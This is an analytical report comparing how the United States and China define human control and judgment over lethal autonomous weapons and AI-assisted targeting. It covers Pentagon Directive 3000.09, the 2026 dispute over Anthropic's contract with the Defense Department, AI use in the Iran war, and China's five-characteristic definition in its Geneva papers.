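# How the United States, China, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom define acceptable human control over lethal AI

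## What human control over a weapon can mean

Armed forces increasingly use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), to find, rank and sometimes attack targets. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom all build or use such systems, and all five governments say that people stay responsible for lethal force, but they mean different things by this. A commander who sends a weapon to hunt for radars over a stretch of coast exercises some control, as does an analyst who approves a target that software has proposed, but they act at different moments and with different information.

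One of the two forms of lethal AI is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it strikes whatever matches a stored "target profile". The user cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Such weapons do not need AI, and the ICRC includes mines, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they or their operators find a target and then destroy themselves in the attack. A missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked does not count. Apart from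 mines, militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator able to step in.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to use force to a person. The ICRC excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons and lists them as a separate military use of AI in its *Frequently asked questions*. A state can therefore accept strict limits on autonomous weapons without changing its targeting software.

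### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle runs from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases. This section uses the NATO version only as a guide, because the United States has its own joint targeting cycle and China, Russia and Israel are not in the alliance. It is a good guide because *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, sets out who decides what, drawing on conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

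The first phase starts when the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad sets of targets such as air defences or supply depots. The commander of the joint force then defines what the operation should achieve, under what circumstances and within what limits. In the second phase, intelligence staff study how the enemy's forces fit together and pick out individual targets, which can take many months. A board under the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, checks that each target serves the objectives and that attacking it would be lawful. Targets that pass go on a list, and protected sites go on a no-strike list. According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting, long before anyone fires a weapon.

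In phase three, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In phase four, the commander approves a prioritised list, which NATO defines as "a formal order to component commands to engage targets". Crews plan and carry out the mission itself only in phase five, following their own shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Phase six is to measure the effects and feed the results back into the commander's objectives.

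Targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the same day, go through similar steps much faster, and the commander can delegate the authority to approve them. The doctrine does not cover close combat or self-defence.

Ekelhof's post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows one routine mission through the cycle. An F-16 carries satellite-guided bombs to a military compound on an overcast night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons and an estimate of civilian harm. The pilot flies to within range, typically without seeing the target, and presses the release switch at about the moment the bomb's computer indicates. The pilot does not gather intelligence or make a legal analysis during the flight, as other people did both days or weeks earlier.

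The table sets that mission beside the two forms of lethal AI.

| Where a person can act | F-16 strike on a compound | Loitering munition that selects radars itself | Attack on a target proposed by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the mission and area | Commander | Commander, who also limits how far and how long the weapon searches | Commander |
| Choosing the target type | Planners, within approved target sets | Planners, through the target profile | Commander and staff, who decide what the software looks for |
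| Identifying the target | Intelligence staff, before take-off | Sensors and software | Software proposes, a person checks |
| Approving the attack | Commander, then the pilot who releases the bomb | Whoever activates the weapon, once for all its strikes | A person, after seeing the proposal |
| Supervising | Tactical command and the pilot | An operator, if the design provides for one | The people who carry out the attack |
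| Aborting | Pilot or command, up to release | An operator with a working link and enough time | Whoever approved or carries out the attack |

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe human control in simpler terms. When a human is "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. When a human is "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When a human is "out of the loop", as with a buried mine, nobody approves the individual attack or can stop it.

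The F-16 pilot is in the loop by any definition but knows rather little. Ekelhof quotes the view of Article 36, a British campaign group, that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense. One could reply that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target that competent people have checked. The term "in the loop" does not help decide between these views because it describes whether a person acted, regardless of what that person understood.

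Labels such as "on the loop" also leave out time. A supervisor is on the loop whether they have ten seconds or an hour to veto a strike. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts who want limits on such weapons, warns in its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* about systems that attack unless a person vetoes the strike within a short period. ICRAC argues that operators under that pressure suppress doubt and look for confirmation. This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have studied in experiments. ICRAC's example is the American Patriot missile-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three aircrew.

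People also disagree about which decisions count as human control. Under a Dutch proposal, the "wider loop", commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call this overly permissive. Ekelhof thinks the usual focus on the operator is too narrow, because control in a modern military is spread over many people at many points. How far planning can replace later control seems to depend on how much can change before the strike, which is very little for a fixed compound but a great deal for a truck on a road.

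### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that every attacker must apply with any weapon. It has no rule written for autonomous weapons.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the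 attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

All three depend on the facts at the moment of the strike, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge them when activating it. In the ICRC's reading, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. This is manageable when the target is a warship, whose military status doesn't change, but much harder when it is a type of utility truck used by both soldiers and fleeing families. The ICRC wants a treaty that limits the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people.

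Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, reads the same law more permissively. Roorda argues that no rule requires a weapon to tell a soldier from a civilian, and that the law instead requires human decisions to attack to have lawful effects. On this reading, people can exercise the necessary judgment earlier, when they decide under what circumstances to allow a system to operate. Both sides want a human to make the legal judgment, but they disagree about how much the human can decide in advance.

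States that accept the three rules also disagree about their content. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies them, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. In a reservation to NATO's doctrine, the United States denies that customary law contains any such presumption for persons or objects. An American officer and a British one applying the rule of distinction to the same blurred image could therefore need different degrees of certainty before attacking.

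A weapons review takes place before any battle. Article 36 of the protocol requires parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China, Russia and the United Kingdom are parties, but the United States and Israel are not. Each state reviews its own weapons for their normal or expected use. A reviewer who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot complete the review, and the ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Software that only proposes targets falls under the article if the state counts it as a means or method of warfare, so states have some choice over whether to review it.

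### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase began in an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month Article 36, which shares its name with the provision on weapons reviews, published *Killer Robots* (2013), which compared the promise with a 2011 doctrine note. In that note, the Ministry of Defence had written that an unmanned aircraft could fire on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to a human, and that this "would be entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 also argued that a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission.

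The group proposed three requirements. Operators and planners had to have adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A human operator had to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assessed the information and executed the attack had to be accountable for its outcome. Control had to cover each individual attack. One attack might include several objects, but control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed to be considered separately.

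Article 36 acknowledged that existing law neither explicitly prohibits autonomous weapons nor explicitly requires such control over each attack, so it wanted a treaty to require it. *What is meaningful human control, anyway*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, objects that the first requirement is redundant because the law already obliges an attacker to gather relevant information. That is largely right about information, but it does not address the requirement of a positive human action for every attack. No existing rule spells out that requirement, and it would do the most to restrict what militaries may build.

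The phrase then spread more widely than its definition. The UN's disarmament research institute observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The ICRC still used the phrase in a November 2026 statement, two months after states in Geneva agreed on a text with its own wording on human judgment and control.

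### Which texts bind a military

The 2013 dispute also showed that a government can promise one thing in parliament and publish something different in a manual. The evidence on the five states comes from several kinds of text, which differ in authority.

A statute is the most binding, because courts can apply it and a defence ministry cannot change it alone. An internal directive, which a ministry issues to its own staff, is the next most binding. Staff can face discipline for ignoring it, but the ministry can usually rewrite or waive it without asking the legislature.

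Doctrine manuals mostly give guidance rather than orders. NATO intends its targeting doctrine "as guidance for NATO commanders and their staffs", and the United States attached ten reservations to it, including one that preserves its right to follow American doctrine in coalition targeting. British forces on national operations were to read the previous edition, *AJP-3.9* (2016), together with the UK's own targeting policy. But subordinates must obey orders issued under a doctrine, such as an approved target list.

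Diplomatic papers address other governments, and no officer has to obey them. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists typical examples from the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus in Geneva. The United States submitted its own paper on autonomy and joined the United Kingdom and nine other states in proposing draft articles. Ministers' statements carry about the same weight, though a parliament can hold a minister to them. Officers' articles in military journals carry the least weight because they commit only the officers who wrote them, but they still deserve attention where a government publishes little else.

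A less authoritative text can be more informative. In 2013 the minister's promise was the official position, but outsiders could learn more from the doctrine note about which attacks the ministry believed to be lawful.

### Five questions for every state

The same five questions can be put to any state's rule, whatever its rank. Article 36's standard of 2013 makes a convenient trial.

1. Which systems does the rule cover? Article 36 meant every weapon used in an attack. Decision-support software comes in only indirectly, because the operator must know why it suggested a target.
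2. What must the human do? Understand the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, and then start the attack by a positive action.
3. When? At each individual attack. Setting limits beforehand is not enough.
4. Who is that human? The operator, together with the people responsible for planning the attack.
5. What happens if someone breaks the rule? Those who assessed the information and executed the attack must answer for the outcome, though Article 36 named no court, penalty or inspector.

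## United States: human judgment without a required human operator

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, first issued Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The latest version known to be public is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to everyone in the department who designs, tests, buys or uses such weapons. The deputy secretary of defense signed it, and the department can replace it without asking Congress.

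### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons with a person on the loop, meaning a supervisor who can override them, also count. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

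A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. The same munition could therefore work as a semi-autonomous weapon when an officer sends it after three tanks that a drone has just filmed, and as an autonomous one when the officer sends it to find any tank of that model in a valley. The directive treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

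The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear for "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the missile's seeker likely to find only the chosen targets. The same missile could therefore fall into either category, depending on the crew's tactics and intentions.

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office at the time of the revision, told the trade publication DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which matters more for lethal AI. Software that ranks targets for headquarters staff, who then send an aircraft,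 seems to fall outside the directive, although the same function inside a weapon is covered.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

Engineers must design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", but other provisions partly clarify the phrase. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended; otherwise, it must break off or request further operator input. Its interface must make clear to trained operators which actions they perform, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

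The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The officials who review a weapon before development check that its design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes", so judgment during planning counts. An officer could choose a target type, set a search area and time limit, and launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. In the terms of the wider debate, the directive permits weapons with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

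The directive also "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Horowitz told reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A former official whose office carried out the revision recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed the department had prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to imagine killer robots in the building's basement.

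The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If "in the loop" means that a person approves each attack, the statement is wrong, because the directive expressly covers weapons that attack without further human input after activation. The official may have been counting the person who activates the weapon, but the public would probably understand the statement as a promise that a person approves every strike.

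The US government explained its preference for "judgment" in a white paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018. It argued that no fixed level of human involvement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting, since a gun that stops incoming missiles has to react faster than a person can. It also argued that an operator can control a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment, for example by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the system recommends. Conversely, software that takes over a task from the operator can sometimes carry out the operator's intention more accurately.

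This is a good argument against a rule that only requires someone to press a button. It is weaker against the standard of the campaign group Article 36, which requires the operator to understand the target and so also rules out reflexive approval. In practice, Article 36 wanted a human action for each attack, while the American wording lets the department decide how much human involvement is enough for each weapon.

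Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but still called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems. Both judgments seem fair, because the directive requires a lot of engineers and officials before a weapon is fielded but specifies much less about what a person must do at the moment of attack.

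### Testing and the senior review

However they buy the weapon, the armed services must test both kinds in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon monitors whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings require more tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning.

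These measures are meant to reduce unintended engagements, which include attacks on people or objects the commander did not mean to hit and civilian harm beyond what the law of war permits. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not eliminating it. The directive gives no numerical limit and assigns work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering.

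Autonomous weapons outside a short list of exemptions also need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. In the first round, before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check for test plans and a preliminary legal review.

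Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official, and the three reviewers check results instead of plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions. The services must have shown that the training, interfaces and doctrine let people exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must have completed their review, which the department requires even though Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not bind the United States.

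A modified weapon goes through both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The table applies the rules to typical cases.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile aimed at a tank that the operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No | Supervised defence of a crewed platform against objects |
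| Similar gun that protects an uncrewed vessel on operations | No | Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects |
| Device that disables equipment without lethal or kinetic force | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic and used only against objects |
| Similar gun that also fires on attacking people by itself | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only objects |
| Loitering munition that hunts any tank of one model | Yes | The operator chose a type, not a specific group |
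| Headquarters software that ranks targets | Apparently outside the directive | Not a weapon system |

In cases of urgent military need, the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgment also appear elsewhere in the directive, so they seem to still apply under a waiver. However, three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the services have met those duties.

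According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 added a requirement that the secretary notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The committees don't have to publish this information.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the senior review is, because they cannot see it work. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the review, Breaking Defense reported. The services may have built nothing beyond the exemptions, or programme managers may have kept their projects semi-autonomous. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review or would.

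### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the military's use of AI. The memorandum does not mention human judgment, but it requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This requirement is closer to supervising a system than to approving each attack.

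The deadline was 3 September 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the department met it, and no replacement text is known to be public. The January 2023 wording is therefore the best available guide to American policy, though it may no longer be in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the timetable. In a 12 June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. If such an incident could make the United States lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country, he wrote, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

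Horowitz, now outside government, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that do not hit their own troops, but that interest protects mainly against malfunction. A weapon can work reliably and still leave very little to human judgment.

No waiver of the directive has become public, and neither has a clear case of a service bypassing it. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the Pentagon discloses so little. Budget cuts could also weaken the rules gradually. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget request would cut funding for the department's operational test office by two-thirds. Under the directive, that office approves the operational test plans for major weapons programmes, so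 the cut could leave the testing duties unchanged but far fewer people to enforce them.

Critics also disagree about whether the directive's definitions still work. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and argues for an update. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which politicians and AI companies often use but which is not a category in the directive. It can mean a weapon without any supervisor, or any weapon that selects its own targets. Most existing defensive guns fit only the second meaning.

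The phrase "selected by an operator" creates a second difficulty. A target counts as selected by an operator even if the operator accepted a machine's suggestion after a two-second glance. The weapon is then semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. The American white paper of 2018 used almost exactly this case, an operator who presses a button by reflex, as its example of control without judgment. The design and training rules still apply to such a weapon, but the three senior officials never have to consider whether its operators exercise judgment.

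### The contract dispute with Anthropic

The department's freedom to rewrite its own rules became a practical issue in early 2026. In January Hegseth issued a memorandum to make the military an "AI-first" force, and the department moved to require that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a contract that excluded the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

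The department wanted changes that removed both limits, and Anthropic refused. The company argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though it did not object to such weapons in principle. In February and March the government responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions." President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

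OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. Under the reported wording, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction applies only where another rule already requires human control, whereas Anthropic's exclusion applied regardless of department policy.

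A rule requiring human control is difficult to find. International humanitarian law does not explicitly state one, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment rather than control. Read literally, the clause may therefore exclude almost nothing. On a more generous reading, "human control" could loosely mean the judgment that the directive requires, in which case the contract repeats duties the department already has.

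OpenAI has argued that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limit. If a court agreed, the January 2023 standard would still apply to the contract even if the policy were rewritten. This would have some value, mainly because it would preserve the testing rules. It would still not give OpenAI what Anthropic had asked for, since the 2023 text permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

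The government has a serious argument for limiting suppliers' control over military AI. Elected officials and the commanders under them, unlike software companies, answer for the use of force. A supplier that could switch off a system in wartime because it disliked the mission would hold a power that no voter had given it. The June memorandum therefore directs the national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. It also orders them to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Observers widely see the termination rule in the memorandum, which Nguyen and Horowitz assess for the Council on Foreign Relations, as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

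If a contract allows whatever department policy allows, the department can expand what the contract allows by changing the policy. In 2026 it was pressing suppliers to give up their own limits while the president was ordering it to rewrite the directive. A supplier's veto was one of the few limits on the use of weapons that the department could not change alone, though such a veto is a poor way to govern weapons.

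### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, the Arms Control Association reported. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

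The draft is more specific than the directive about what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. Another clause would bar using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. These provisions would give investigators something to examine after a bad strike, which the word "appropriate" alone does not. They would still not require a person to approve each attack, and NOTUS noted that the draft does not specify what human judgment would look like.

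The same draft recommends a separate command for robotics and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service would add its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

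The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal memorandum of 30 November that sets 7 January 2027 as the date for submitting a commander's name to the president and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command by statute, but the officials in charge wrote that if it does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". They describe the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and "winning the cost exchange", meaning destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The published mission statement does not mention human judgment.

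That omission may not mean much, because the directive applies to every part of the department. But the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of special operations forces and the directors of defence agencies are the officials who must submit weapons for senior review. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If these include developing and buying its own weapons, the rewritten directive would have to add its commander to the list, or it would be unclear who must submit those weapons. Cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks would also strain a process in which three of the department's most senior officials approve each substantial modification. The department could respond by adding reviewers, granting broader approvals that cover many versions at once, or issuing more waivers.

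### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

American forces used AI on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran, mainly to help people find and rank targets. The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February, during the contract dispute. The press has named two systems: Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and data platform, and Anthropic's Claude. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

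The figure works out at one attack every 86 seconds, but that average shows very little about how much time people spent checking each one. Many teams work in parallel, and intelligence staff may have chosen and checked fixed targets such as bases months earlier, as the normal targeting cycle allows. "Helped to orchestrate" could also mean anything from proposing a target to drafting a schedule.

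Officials have consistently said that humans make the final decision. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data and said that people would always decide what to shoot and when. The official who spoke to NOTUS in June repeated that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. No public evidence contradicts the claim that people approved the strikes. The department has not published figures that would show what approval involved, such as how many proposed targets staff rejected and how long they spent reviewing each one.

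In the best-known error of the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab in the first days of fighting that its records listed as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data. Whether AI contributed is disputed, and nobody has publicly established that it did. If the record was old, an analyst without software could have made the same mistake. AI can make such a mistake harder to catch, because software that draws on an old record can put the target in front of an approving officer sooner and among many more proposals, which leaves less time for someone to look for a recent image. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September gave a similar warning, that targeting could move faster than human checks.

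Directive 3000.09 probably had little bearing on this. Planning software is not a weapon system, and a guided bomb aimed at a building that an officer has approved is semi-autonomous at most, so neither needs the senior review. The rule of precautions still applied to the officers involved. In his letter, Gallego asked Hegseth how the new directive would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations. The Senate draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the American standard from weapons to targeting software.

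## China: a ban on a narrowly defined class of weapons

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has published no counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Outsiders know China's position on autonomous weapons mainly from papers its diplomats submitted to the CCW talks in Geneva. Those papers do not bind the PLA, but they are unusually precise about which weapons China would ban.

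On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, noted that the proposal covered only use, so states could still develop and build such weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to Elsa Kania's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CNAS, 2018). A swarm could win that contest and still fall far outside the class of weapons that China wanted to ban, so the two announcements don't necessarily conflict, though the timing looks hypocritical.

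### The five characteristics

China defined that class in a position paper for the 2018 talks and repeated the definition almost unchanged in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It submitted the 2022 paper in English, so the wording is its own and not a translator's. A weapon in the class has these characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries a payload sufficient to kill.
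2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what humans expect.

Other delegations had similar worries. According to a summary of the April 2018 talks by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, they discussed a "stop button" and machines that might redefine their targets through self-learning.

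In 2018 China used the five characteristics to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon had to have all five to count as one. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems and used the five characteristics to describe the unacceptable ones. It proposed that states prohibit these through a legal instrument modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not to develop or build them. A close copy would therefore leave states as free to develop unacceptable autonomous weapons as China's 2018 proposal did.

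For China, an acceptable system may have a high degree of autonomy but is "always under human control". China says this means that people can use the system in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. None of this requires a person to approve each attack, so a human on the loop would be enough.

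### How one abort function lifts the ban

China proposes to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon that lacks any one of them would not be banned. For example, if engineers took a weapon with all five and added a radio receiver through which an operator could call off the attack, the weapon would no longer have the third characteristic. The ban would then not cover it, even if it still learned unpredictably and killed whoever was nearby. The law of armed conflict would still forbid anyone to use it indiscriminately.

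The table applies both of China's descriptions to some typical cases.

| System | Characteristics it lacks | Banned? | Fits "acceptable"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that hunts radars, with a working abort link | Termination, indiscriminate killing, evolution | No | Yes, if its use is lawful |
| The same munition with no link after launch | Indiscriminate killing, evolution | No | No, because nobody can suspend it |
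| Armed swarm that learns in combat and obeys an abort command | Termination, and probably indiscriminate killing | No | Yes, if people can always suspend it and its use is lawful |
| Simple buried anti-personnel mine | Evolution | No | No, because nobody can suspend it |
| Weapon with all five characteristics | None | Yes | No |

The mine arguably has four of the five characteristics, but China would probably answer that it is automatic rather than autonomous, a distinction it wants the Geneva talks to draw. The munition without a link is a harder case. Under China's definitions it is not unacceptable, because it does not evolve or kill indiscriminately, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it once it is in the air. China presents its two classes as covering all autonomous weapons, but many ordinary designs seem to fit neither.

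The 2022 paper could be read more broadly. The characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five, which might mean that states could add other kinds of weapon later. But if a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, adding a sixth would make the class smaller. China also states that weapons with all five "clearly" pose serious humanitarian risks, which does not strictly imply that weapons with four are harmless. A negotiator could use that statement to argue for a wider ban, but nothing in the paper suggests that China would support one.

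### China's reasons and its critics

China defends the narrow scope by arguing that the broader the discussion, the less likely states are to agree on anything. It adds that the purpose of the CCW is not to prohibit all conventional weapons. The technology behind autonomous weapons also has civilian uses, and autonomy has military value because a weapon that depends less on people can adapt and survive better in combat.

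China's most substantial argument is that a weapon can be autonomous at some links of what the paper calls the killing chain without causing indiscriminate harm. The chain runs from observation through orientation and decision to action. A missile that steers itself towards a ship chosen by an officer, for example, is autonomous at one link and poses no special danger to anyone else. China therefore warns that a general ban on autonomy could weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful uses of the technology. This is a sound objection to a general ban, but it does not explain why a weapon that nobody can control or stop must also be able to teach itself new abilities before states prohibit it.

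In 2022, seven European states proposed a different division between banned and regulated weapons, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* presents alongside the Chinese one. They would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest by "ensuring appropriate human control". Their banned class is also small, since almost every weapon is under some commander's authority. But the European test depends only on human control and responsibility, so a weapon could fail it even if it doesn't learn or kill indiscriminately.

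Kania wrote in Lawfare in 2018 that China had characterised autonomous weapons "very narrowly, with many exclusions". The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the definition "somewhat narrow".

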